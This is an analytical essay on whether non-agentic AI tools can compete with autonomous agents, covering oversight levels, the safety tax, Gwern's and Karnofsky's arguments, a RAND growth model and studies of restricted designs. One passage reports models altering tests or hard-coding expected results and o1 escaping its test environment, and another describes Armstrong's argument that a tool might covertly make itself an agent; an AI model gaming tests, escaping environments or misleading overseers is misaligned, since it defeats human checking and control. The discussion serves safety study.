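# Competitiveness of Non-Agentic AI Designs and Economic Pressure Toward Autonomy

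## Tools, agents and what it means to be competitive

Non-agentic AI systems answer questions, make predictions or carry out fixed steps, while people make the decisions and act on them. Some AI safety researchers favour these designs because a system that takes no actions of its own has fewer ways to cause harm. Critics usually reply that they cannot compete with AI agents, which act for themselves, because companies and armies will prefer agents for being faster, cheaper or more capable. The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how large the advantage of agents is and in which kinds of work, and partly because people on both sides use "agent", "competitive" and "human in the loop" in several senses.

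### One invoice, four arrangements

An ordinary office task might start when a supplier writes to complain that a wholesaler is two weeks late paying a bill for €8,400. Somebody has to find the order, compare it with the delivery record, work out why the payment stalled, settle the right sum and answer the letter.

A clerk can do this with a tool, meaning an AI system that returns an answer, prediction or plan and leaves every action to a person. She pastes the documents into a chat window. The model returns a draft reply and an explanation that the bill charges for 40 crates but the warehouse signed for 36. She confirms the count with the warehouse, makes the payment and sends the reply herself.

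With a person in the loop, the software fetches the records, prepares a payment of €7,560 and writes to the supplier, but waits for the clerk's approval before each action. With a person on the loop, it pays and writes without waiting, while the clerk watches a running log and can stop a payment. With the person out of the loop, the software finds the overdue bill, pays it and moves on to the next without anyone approving or watching, and the clerk sees the payment only in the month-end accounts, if at all.

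An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. The invoice software fits that definition once the clerk stops approving every action. While she still approves each one, the software is built like an agent but restricted much like a tool, and vendors still tend to sell it as an agent.

The loop terms owe much to the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into those that use force only on a human command (in the loop), those that select and attack targets while an operator can override them (on the loop), and those that need no human input (out of the loop). It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too limited to matter. The same caution applies in an accounts office, where a clerk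 who watches three hundred payments an hour is on the loop in name only, because she has too little time to check them.

The phrase "human in the loop" is also ambiguous. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three separate traditions. In aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in weapons policy to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback that developers can use for more training. A buyer may therefore expect protection from harm but get a system that just asks someone to approve its actions. Mitchell and colleagues stress that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable.

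### Autonomy as a setting

Human in, on and out of the loop are coarse categories, and autonomy can be graded more finely. Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for operating undersea equipment remotely, and the levels of driving automation follow the same pattern. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's role.

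Their worked example holds everything else constant. One model, with one set of tools on one computer, receives one request: to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. When the user is an operator, she plans the research and the software suggests search queries or completes her code. When she is a collaborator, the two divide a shared plan between them, and she can take over the software's part at any time. When she is a consultant, the software leads and asks for her preferences and expertise. As an approver she hears from it only when it needs a password, hits some other obstacle or wants a signature on a consequential step. As an observer she can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all. (The labels are treacherous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the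 AI, and a fairly passive one that contributes only when a person calls on it.)

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable model stop for permission at every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a narrow job.

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, has several permission modes that give it different degrees of autonomy. According to Anthropic's documentation, in plan mode the software reads files and proposes changes without making them, which is nearly a tool. In manual mode it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, so a person is in the loop. In auto mode a second model reviews actions in the person's place, and a person is on the loop only if the user is watching. A bypass mode drops almost all the checks. Users can switch between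 plan, manual and auto modes mid-session with a keystroke, without changing the model. The surrounding product seems to matter more than the model does. When Anthropic compared conversations served by the same model, people still left more of the decisions to the software in Claude Code than in the chat products.

A developer that sells AI tools can often sell an agent by changing some of the software around the model, and the reverse is also true. Developers therefore usually don't have to choose between the two when they build a model, which removes one version of the dispute over competitiveness. The exceptions are designs in which the training itself aims at a system that only predicts or explains. Developers of these systems have to choose early, and the choice is more expensive to reverse.

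Autonomy is also different from reach, the ability to affect things. Feng and colleagues give the example of software that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator. It has a great deal of autonomy and very little reach. Such software is one kind of bounded system, a tool or limited agent whose design fixes its permitted actions, duration or scope in advance. An invoice agent that can pay only known suppliers, can never pay more than €500, and shuts down after an hour is also a bounded system, even if nobody watches it.

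Claude Duet, an agent that Anthropic released as a research preview in October 2026, combines the two sorts of control. It can search a small firm's accounts for unpaid invoices. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*, Anthropic designed it to ask permission before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. Some other actions, such as trading securities or transferring money between accounts, are off limits even if the user approves them, so those limits still hold when a tired user approves every request.

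### The safety tax

Controls add work for people. The clerk who approves payments spends minutes on each one, and the €500 ceiling leaves the larger bills to her. Researchers call this burden the safety tax, or alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system compared with the best less safe alternative. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, applies the term to making a system aligned (roughly, making it pursue what people intend) and includes developer time and computing power as well as weaker results.

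The LessWrong entry describes two limiting cases. With no tax, the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. With the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance, so the choice is between an unsafe system and no system, and in practice nobody makes the system safe. According to the entry, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

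*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could also be below zero, since a safer system might work better. InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, is one good precedent. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, reports in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that raters preferred one version's answers to those of the original GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. He adds that the comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may carry a tax of their own when a model refuses a legitimate request.

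Some invented figures for the invoice case show how the tax can change sign. Suppose the wholesaler handles 500 bills a month, the clerk takes three minutes to check each proposed payment, her time costs €30 an hour, and a wrong payment costs €400 on average to put right. Checking then costs €750 a month. If the software errs on one bill in a hundred, unchecked mistakes cost €2,000 a month, so a clerk who catches them all saves a net €1,250 and the tax is negative. If it errs on one in a thousand, mistakes cost only €200 and checking makes a net loss of €550. Checking breaks even at about one error in 270 bills, or one in 130 if she catches only half of the mistakes. The size of the tax therefore depends on how reliable the software is and how attentive the checker is, and both can change while the design stays the same.

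### Performance, cost and date

A safer design that "can't compete" might fall short on performance, cost or timing, which Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, and cost-competitive to the extent that it is as cheap to build and run. It is date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as its rivals are, or not much later.

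He uses value learning as an example of a design that passes on two counts and fails on the third. By value learning he means schemes that train the most advanced AI systems to have human values. He rates it very performance-competitive and fairly cost-competitive, because it would build on the best existing systems and sacrifice little of either kind of competitiveness. But he suspects that it is harder to get right than other approaches and would therefore arrive late. He presents these ratings as quick impressions, and they matter less than the distinction between the three kinds of competitiveness.

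How much a failure matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first system past some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive lead. A rival project that finishes 100 days later loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In an economy that changes over decades, the same delay hardly matters, and the outcome depends on cost and performance. Another of his cases is closer to the invoice agent with its spending limit. It concerns impact regularization, a family of proposals for making AI systems avoid large effects on the world. Kokotajlo thinks such systems could perform well enough in a gradually changing economy but do badly as advisers to leaders in a power struggle, where useful advice has to have large effects. A bounded system might likewise be competitive in accounting but not in military planning.

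Leike's three taxes (on performance, development and time to deployment) are nearly the same as this scheme, but one difference matters for tools. His development tax covers the effort of aligning a model before release, whereas the clerk spends three minutes on every bill for as long as the firm uses the system. That time belongs under Kokotajlo's cost of operating the system. For designs that keep a person in the loop, this verification cost, the time and money people spend checking AI output before they rely on it, is probably the larger part of the tax.

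Tools and closely supervised systems may be ready to sell sooner than autonomous agents. An assistant that drafts payments for approval can go on sale while it still makes mistakes, whereas an agent that pays unsupervised has to wait until somebody trusts it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found near-universal agreement that having a human in the loop is the current default, and a wide expectation that people will move from in the loop to on the loop. One participant, discussing the energy industry, expected to release the human gradually as confidence in the system grew. If that is the usual path, supervised systems have a head start, but it is temporary.

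### Three claims that people run together

By late 2026 the leading laboratories were selling agents. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* described Duet alongside Meta's Muse, which had been downloaded millions of times, and OpenAI's "dots", always-on agents that pursue a user's goals across workplace applications. *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (International Business Times, 2026) noted that the dots run on GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September. Anthropic reported in June that sessions with its Claude models increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks, whereas a year earlier most had been conversations. Few of these products run entirely without human involvement, and Duet still asks for approval before making a payment.

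The launches bear on only part of the argument, because the usual objection to non-agentic designs contains three claims, each of which could be true while another is false.

The productivity claim is that agents get more or better work done for the money than people using tools do. The best-known argument for it comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen. The evidence is mixed even at the companies that build agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its agents now complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, yet they fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one category. A completion rate also doesn't show how an agent compares with a researcher who uses the same model as a tool, which is the comparison that matters here.

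The market claim is that buyers will choose agents because agents are more productive, and that inference needs support. A firm may reject the more productive system because it would be liable for the errors, or because its insurer objects. Buyers may also adopt agents that are no more productive, because they like delegating or because the supplier has made agents the default. From 14 August 2026, Anthropic started new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on most of its subscription plans, as it had announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October it said that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Many users will have moved to the more autonomous setting by leaving their settings unchanged, so their use of it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

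The inevitability claim, that nobody can prevent the shift, needs its own argument because markets often favour things that governments then restrict. Leike writes that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford significant alignment taxes, and that even 10 percent might be prohibitive, but only if nobody enforces common standards. The researcher Paul Christiano, whose view LessWrong summarises, says that companies and governments can find the will to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it. At least one field already has a binding rule. A participant in the interview study who works on defence surveillance described a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, and *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* treats that law as ruling out a move to human-on-the-loop oversight, however good the technology becomes. It is less clear whether such rules survive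 when a rival state has none.

The sections that follow test these claims in turn, beginning with the reasons why an agent might outperform a tool at all.

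## Why agents might outperform tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). The institute's researchers hoped to give a future superintelligent machine goals that were reliably "Friendly" to humans, and Karnofsky thought they had overlooked a simpler option. Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes, he wrote, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. He can then print the route, ignore it or change the settings.

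Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed body of data. The tool then reports that action, its likely results and the alternatives, whereas the agent carries it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can always write the version that reports if they can separate the calculation from what follows, as they can with nearly all existing software. He expected the same to hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. He thought AGI would be extraordinarily useful as a tool, and much safer than as an agent.

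Some people had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answered that a tool can take its data as given and, where more would help, recommend what to collect and why. He added that people could stop reviewing a kind of request once experience showed it to be harmless. Others had said that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky didn't deny this, but said that such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop the launch of unsafe agents. He didn't address how far a cautious developer would fall behind.

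### Waiting for a person

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that developers who cautiously build tools will fall behind, because tools get less done than agents and also end up less intelligent.

The economic half of the argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much faster a job can run when only part of it speeds up. If a fraction f of the time goes to a step that stays the same, the whole job can never run more than 1/f times as fast. Gwern's example is a person who oversees a high-frequency trading algorithm and accounts for half of the delay in each decision. Improving the algorithm can then at most double the speed of each decision.

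The effect grows as the software gets faster. Suppose the wholesaler's software takes three minutes to prepare a payment and the clerk takes three minutes to check it. Removing her would make the job twice as fast. If the software becomes ten times faster, the job takes 3.3 minutes, including her three, and removing her would make it eleven times faster. Gwern therefore expects firms to replace the overseer eventually, even with a system that is worse in many other respects.

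The value of speed varies widely, though. A trading firm competes over microseconds, but a company gains nothing by paying a bill within eighteen seconds when it is due in thirty days. In an accounts office, the clerk's wages matter more than the delay, and the firm can reduce both by having her review only large payments. Amdahl's law also limits the time saved by removing her, because the other steps take as long as before. How often people are the slowest step needs to be measured. If a supplier takes two days to confirm a delivery, an unsupervised agent also has to wait two days.

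Gwern's next premise is that people add errors. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the programs did most of the playing and the humans chose among the moves the programs suggested. Gwern says that from about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing humans made mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Humans now mostly prepare the openings.

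He says similarly that human error causes most airliner accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots make flying safer on balance. This evidence is weaker than the chess evidence because the share of accidents that pilots cause doesn't show how many they prevent, and prevented accidents aren't investigated. Chess is also an unusually favourable case for the machine because everything relevant is on the board, whereas the clerk may know something that isn't in the file, such as that the warehouse miscounted last week.

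Gwern also argues that people who rely on software lose the skill to check it, as drivers do when they follow satellite navigation, and that past some point their corrections do more harm than good. He cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran up heavy losses, as an example of where this leads. Such a firm, he says, can't keep many people in the loop and stay profitable, so staff struggle to work out what is wrong and step in. The example shows the competitive pressure, but it also shows that an unsupervised system can lose money faster than people can stop it.

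The last economic premise is that customers want results more than advice. For example, they would rather arrive than receive good directions, and have the profit than be told which stock to buy. Gwern concludes that buyers will systematically prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. He allows that regulation, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and the risk that many systems fail at once may slow or even stop adoption, but maintains that the pressure to adopt agents will always exist. His position is therefore milder than his essay's title suggests, and compatible with tools surviving in particular industries for a long time.

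One of Gwern's cases doesn't quite fit the argument. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting which one a viewer would watch next. It switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn reward. The work's lead author called the switch YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, because the new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern describes this as an agent replacing a tool, but viewers still chose what to watch. The gain came from how YouTube trained the system, which is the subject of the other half of Gwern's essay.

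### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern considers the argument about intelligence the more important one, and he offers a short proof. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose to answer without acting, and it can do better where acting helps. The best agent therefore always matches or beats the best tool. He adds that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful and must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

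The proof depends heavily on those conditions. It compares the best possible system of each kind, but a firm has to choose among systems that exist. An invoice agent that is still learning when not to pay is worse than a tool, and someone pays for its mistakes while it learns. The proof also doesn't account for price or the damage done by mistakes.

Gwern's examples are more persuasive. Some data are much more informative than others, so a system that chooses its own can learn faster. Suppose a model has to find the amount, between €0 and €10,000, above which a firm's managers insist on seeing a bill. If it learns from randomly chosen bills, it needs on the order of a thousand to place the threshold within €10. If it can ask about particular amounts, it can start at €5,000, halve the range with each answer and finish in about ten questions. He cites a similar theoretical result, in which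 the number of examples needed for an error rate ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). The saving is largest in toy problems, but adaptive clinical trials and other sequential experiments use the same principle and can often stop after a fraction of the usual sample.

He finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to compute on a hard question. During training, an algorithm can choose the next examples or the size of each adjustment, and other algorithms can design the network itself. The last level is the outside world, where a system tries something and learns from the result.

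DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is his main example of learning from results. It first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, met positions that no human game contained, and became superhuman. A program that only imitates people can fail badly in unfamiliar situations, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and their games don't show how to respond to them. Learning to grip an object with a robot arm from fixed data is even harder. A collection of random arm movements would probably include no successful grip, so a system has to try its best guess, learn from the result and try again.

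Karnofsky's answer about data collection works better for some of these examples than for others. A person can easily approve ten questions about invoices. Nobody could approve every move in AlphaGo's games against itself, but this wasn't necessary because a bad move on a simulated board does no harm. The developers only had to decide once to let the program play there. Real autonomy matters when a system has to take a great many actions, simulation is inadequate and mistakes have consequences. Some robotics and laboratory work meets these conditions, but the category is much smaller than Gwern's claim that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems would suggest.

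The disagreement is partly about how to define agency. Gwern counts a network's choice of what to attend to as a kind of agency, and nearly every current language model makes that choice, including one that only drafts letters. By his standard the clerk's chat assistant is already somewhat agentic, though it's a tool if the test is who approves the payments. Gwern would probably reply that this boundary is artificial. He points out that Google Maps changes the traffic it predicts, since drivers follow its directions, and that Google doubtless runs constant experiments on its users to increase traffic and advertising revenue. He calls Google Maps a "secret agent". This is a good objection to treating it as a harmless calculator, but it doesn't show that Google Maps would pick better routes if it also drove the car.

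Gwern admits that the methods he favours are harder to implement and can need much more computing power for training. He calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. He still expects agents' advantage to grow as computers improve. This view is close to the researcher Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods backed by computation tend to beat hand-built ones.

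### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that a tool would remain a tool. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. The best plans use those resources most effectively, and they include the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anything else the owner has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might do this without saying so openly, either as a side effect of something complicated or just by arranging for people always to consult the tool and follow its advice.

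A commenter objected that tools are passive. If someone tells a tool to do a limited job and stop, creating an agent that carries on would disobey the instruction to stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains. The commenter still disagreed, saying that Google Maps doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Elsewhere in the discussion, Armstrong said that he could easily construct a toy case where his argument holds, and that the real question was how far it generalises.

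His post makes two separate claims. The first is that a good planner will sometimes recommend building an agent. The planner need only consider changes to itself among its options and rank plans purely by results. But this claim assumes that agents are more effective, so it can't be evidence that they are. The second claim is that a tool might be motivated to mislead people about its plan. This assumes that the system already cares what happens after it has answered, which is the point in dispute.

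The modest claim still matters commercially because businesses may adopt agents on the advice of their AI tools. A wholesaler who asks an AI tool how to cut the cost of paying bills may well be told to let the software pay them. A human consultant might say the same. The wholesaler can refuse, or ask for the best plan that keeps a person in charge of payments, but a wholesaler with rivals and no strong view will probably take the advice. Another commenter observed that automation naturally progresses from answering questions to being a tool to being an agent anyway.

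### Prediction underneath, agency on top

The computer scientist Boaz Barak grants that agents are useful and doesn't claim that tools alone could deliver the same economic benefits, but he disagrees with Gwern about where intelligence comes from. He argues that it grows with the computing power used in training, and that the most practical way to use a lot of computing power is to predict existing text. A model can make trillions of small adjustments on static data, where the right answer is always available for comparison, but not if it has to act and wait for a reward before each one. Barak therefore described systems of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation as an enormous predictor, which had used 99.9 percent of the computing power, with a thin layer on top that turned it into a chatbot or an agent.

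If that is right, a developer that sticks to tools gives up little intelligence. But it also means that anyone with the predictor can easily add the layer, so Barak's reply weakens only the part of Gwern's case about intelligence.

Training methods have changed a good deal since he made the argument. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the two main methods. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a fixed dataset, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own output. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training, which fits Barak's account. It then describes very little progress in scaling up pre-training, and a shift toward applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pre-trained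 models.

This second stage seems to have produced large gains. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so all its improvements over 18 months came from later training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do things that no amount of extra computation while answering could achieve, but cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

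Spending later shifted toward reinforcement learning. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reported that laboratories generally spent little on it compared with pre-training. In February 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind, Meta and Apple, was now working mostly on reinforcement learning, although a data supplier's workload is a poor guide to how developers divide their computing power. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026), a consultancy's article, the programming assistant company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model had used more computing power in reinforcement learning than in the pre-training of its base model. This comparison is more direct, but it is secondhand. If it is correct, the figure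 of 99.9 percent is badly out of date for at least one commercial system.

Barak's broader point holds up better than his figure. The reinforcement learning in these examples starts from a model that has already learned by prediction, and a training stage's share of computing power doesn't measure how much it contributes to the model's ability. Gwern was right that models would need to learn from their own attempts to reach the best performance. He also wrote that this was a terrible way to start from scratch, and developers mostly avoid starting that way.

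Even so, a model trained this way isn't necessarily used as an agent. Patel and Kourabi say that OpenAI's training of o1 helped most in subjects where answers can be verified, and a tool can give those answers. They describe how o3 can zoom in on a photograph, reason about what it finds, run calculations and say where the picture was taken. That is almost exactly what Gwern meant by a system that chooses its own computations, but the user still decides what to do with the location. A developer could get most of the benefit of reinforcement learning and still sell a tool.

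*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?*, a LessWrong discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's post, credited him with roughly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but judged that Gwern's prediction was winning because people were turning the generators into agents as fast as possible. This judgment was about what developers were building and did not settle where their models' intelligence came from.

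Developers may have limited choice over whether their AI systems become agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI systems tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include two behaviours that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected results or altering the tests, and OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The supplement says laboratories are also trying to make agents, because users want them and investors are excited about them.

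These cases are good evidence that training for success can produce persistence that nobody requested. They're weaker evidence that it turns tools into agents, because the models in these tests already had a task and the means to act on files or computers. Anthropic, for instance, observed the cheating in agentic programming environments. A better test would train a model just as intensely, but only to produce answers, and then check whether it tried to influence what people did with those answers. If it did, tools would lose much of their safety advantage while still taking up their users' time.

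### RAND's two economies

None of these arguments quantifies the advantage. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2025) tries to estimate it for a whole economy from 2025 to 2045. He compares a Tool World, where AI only assists people, with an Agent World, where AI systems work and do research on their own at least as well as humans and can copy themselves.

Both worlds have a standard production function, in which output Y depends on physical capital K, technology A and labour. The exponent α, capital's share of output, is 0.35. In Tool World the only labour is that of H human workers:

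Y = K^α × (A × H)^(1 − α)

In Agent World M AI workers join them, each worth ω humans, with ω somewhere between 1 and 10:

Y = K^α × (A × (H + ωM))^(1 − α)

The number of AI workers is proportional to C, the stock of computing hardware:

M = χ × C

Here χ is the number of full-time AI workers that a unit of hardware can run. The economy spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of its output on hardware each year, while the price of hardware falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches a floor. AI workers raise output, and some of that output goes to hardware that runs more AI workers. Starting in a year between 2026 and 2030, χ also rises as hardware gets cheaper. Sytsma uses this to represent AI systems that replicate themselves.

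Technology improves through research:

Ȧ = λ × R^β × A^φ

Ȧ is the rate at which knowledge grows, R is research effort, and λ is a constant chosen to make the model match productivity growth in 2025. Sytsma sets β to 1, so twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and starts φ at 0.45. With that value, each doubling of knowledge (A) cuts the percentage growth that a given number of researchers can sustain by about a third. Sytsma describes a higher φ as making ideas harder to find, whereas in the printed equation it makes them easier to find, but ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows on either reading. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers add to the total number of researchers, and each counts as 1 to 20 humans.

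Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values drawn from these ranges. His results table gives the following averages.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.55 |

In the model, an economy without AI grows by 1.8 percent a year. Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median case. Tool World grows faster in about 2 percent of runs, by roughly 0.1 points, because the agents in those runs are inefficient and short of hardware.

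The report's prose variously describes Agent World in 2045 as three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times as large as Tool World. The table's 3.55 is the figure to use, but it is a mean, which makes it easy to misread. An economy that grows by 5.8 percent a year instead of 2.0 percent is only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median growth rates give a ratio of about 1.7. The mean ratio is higher because compounding gives the fastest runs much more weight. A single run out of 1,000 in which Agent World ended up a thousand times larger would add 1 to the mean ratio, and Sytsma says the gap reaches several orders of magnitude in some runs. A typical run still shows an enormous gain, with Agent World about two-thirds richer.

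The gains are also very uneven within Agent World. Growth improves only slightly where AI agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce. Where they make up 90 percent or more, the advantage by 2045 is at least 15 points a year, and considerably more in some of Sytsma's figures. If the model is right, a country that adopts agents cautiously gains little at first, and would lose little by waiting until the late stages approach. However, the model's results depend most on χ, whose range spans a factor of a thousand. Sytsma classes it as highly speculative, with no direct evidence.

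Sytsma also estimates that Tool World's safety benefit would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to justify choosing it, counting only the period to 2045. The lower figure applies to a very risk-averse planner, who gives less weight to the spectacular runs. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 times. Sytsma calls the threshold relatively modest, and it's hard to disagree if the danger is a catastrophe that could permanently end or disempower humanity. But the same model also shows why people would hurry, since bringing forward by one year the date at which agents can replicate is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP in the median case.

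Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from how he defines the two worlds. Tool World contains no AI labour. It also rests on the severe assumption that tools speed up research but have no direct effect on production, so software that lets a clerk handle twice as many bills adds nothing to her output. If tools instead doubled every worker's effective labour by 2045, the production function would give 57 percent more output (2 to the power of 0.65), even before any extra investment. The doubling is hypothetical, but it would close most of the gap in the median case.

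Agent World treats humans and AI workers as perfect substitutes. Its equation adds their labour together, so output can keep rising on AI labour alone. If some work still needs people, that work becomes the slowest step and growth slows, as Amdahl's law would suggest. Sytsma notes that studies of current generative AI suggest it complements human workers instead of replacing them. He also sets the minimum value of ω at 1, which rules out agents less productive than an average person, though he says existing systems may be less productive than that.

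Charles Jones, with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, concluded in 2019 that automating research could sharply increase innovation, but that steps which still need human input might cap growth. In later work on what he calls the AI dilemma, as Sytsma summarises it, Charles Jones argues that growth stays fairly constrained and manageable as long as human labour holds AI progress back. On this view, the reliance on human labour that makes tools less profitable also helps make them safer. If AI can in effect multiply its own researchers, both explosive growth and loss of human control become real possibilities. He finds that under some attitudes to risk, even explosive growth wouldn't justify an extreme danger.

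Sytsma excludes that danger by assuming that developers in Agent World have solved alignment and that nobody pays for accidents, shutdowns or mass unemployment. The model also contains only one economy, so it can't show what happens to a country or firm that holds back while others don't. It estimates what society might give up by never using AI as labour. The wholesaler faces a smaller choice, between software that pays every bill alone and software that pays most of them and leaves the doubtful ones to the clerk. Neither production function includes the clerk's approval or the limit it sets on how many bills the software can pay.

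## Measuring what a safer design costs

The wholesaler could measure the effect of the clerk's approval by running the same software on the same 500 bills twice, once with her approving each payment and once without. For each run, it would record how many bills the software settled correctly, how long the work took, how much the work cost and how much harm the mistakes did. The difference between the two runs is the safety tax, provided that nothing else changed.

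A comparison between last year's chat assistant and this year's agent fails that condition, because the newer product usually contains a better model. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a restricted design called CaMeL on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. The restriction lowered GPT-4.1's completion rate by 17 points, from 81.2 to 64.3 percent, and the newer GPT-5.5's by 5 points, from 87.5 to 82.1 percent. Comparing restricted GPT-4.1 with unrestricted GPT-5.5 would give a difference of 23 points, which greatly overstates the effect of the restriction on either model. A firm that moved from unrestricted GPT-4.1 to restricted GPT-5.5 would not have lost any performance on these tasks.

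The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and sequence of steps, also has to stay the same. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 89 programming tasks with no restrictions. It succeeded in 71.9 percent of attempts in OpenAI's Codex and 34.5 percent in xAI's Grok Build. That gap is about twice the largest drop that any model in the study showed under the strictest security policy.

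Even careful studies sometimes miss one of these conditions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a system with enforced permissions failed to carry out 6 of 54 harmless tasks, while Claude Opus 5 alone failed 1 of 30. The system let through 9 of 117 attempts to get around the rules, compared with 53 of 59 for Claude alone. The study calls this comparison directional because the samples differ. That difference probably can't explain such a large security gain, but the estimated loss in task completion depends on a single failure among Claude's 30 tasks.

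### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a task fails with probability p if nobody reviews it and q if somebody does. Each failure costs L, and each review costs c. The expected cost is pL without review and c + qL with it, so review pays when

c < (p − q) × L

In a hypothetical case, a $10 review that cuts the failure rate from 5 percent to 1 percent saves an average of 4 percent of the cost of a failure. The review is worth buying if a failure costs more than $250. If a failure costs $100, the firm loses an average of $6 per review, and if it costs $2,000, the firm gains an average of $70.

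As with the wholesaler's bills, review is harder to justify when the software is more reliable. If review cuts failures from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, a failure has to cost more than $1,250 before the same $10 is worth spending. Firms with reliable agents therefore have good reason to stop checking routine work, but much less reason to stop checking cases where a failure would be expensive. Because the rule uses averages, it understates the value of review where one failure could ruin the firm. Firms will also tend to leave losses that fall on other people out of L.

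A restriction built into the software has a further cost, because it may stop the system from finishing legitimate work. If it lowers the share of tasks completed from s to t, and each completed task is worth V, the restriction pays when

c + (s − t) × V < (p − q) × L

Here p is the chance of a harmful outcome without the restriction, and q is the chance with it. To use this version, a buyer needs to know both what the restriction prevents and what it hinders, and few studies measure both.

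### Fixing the plan in advance

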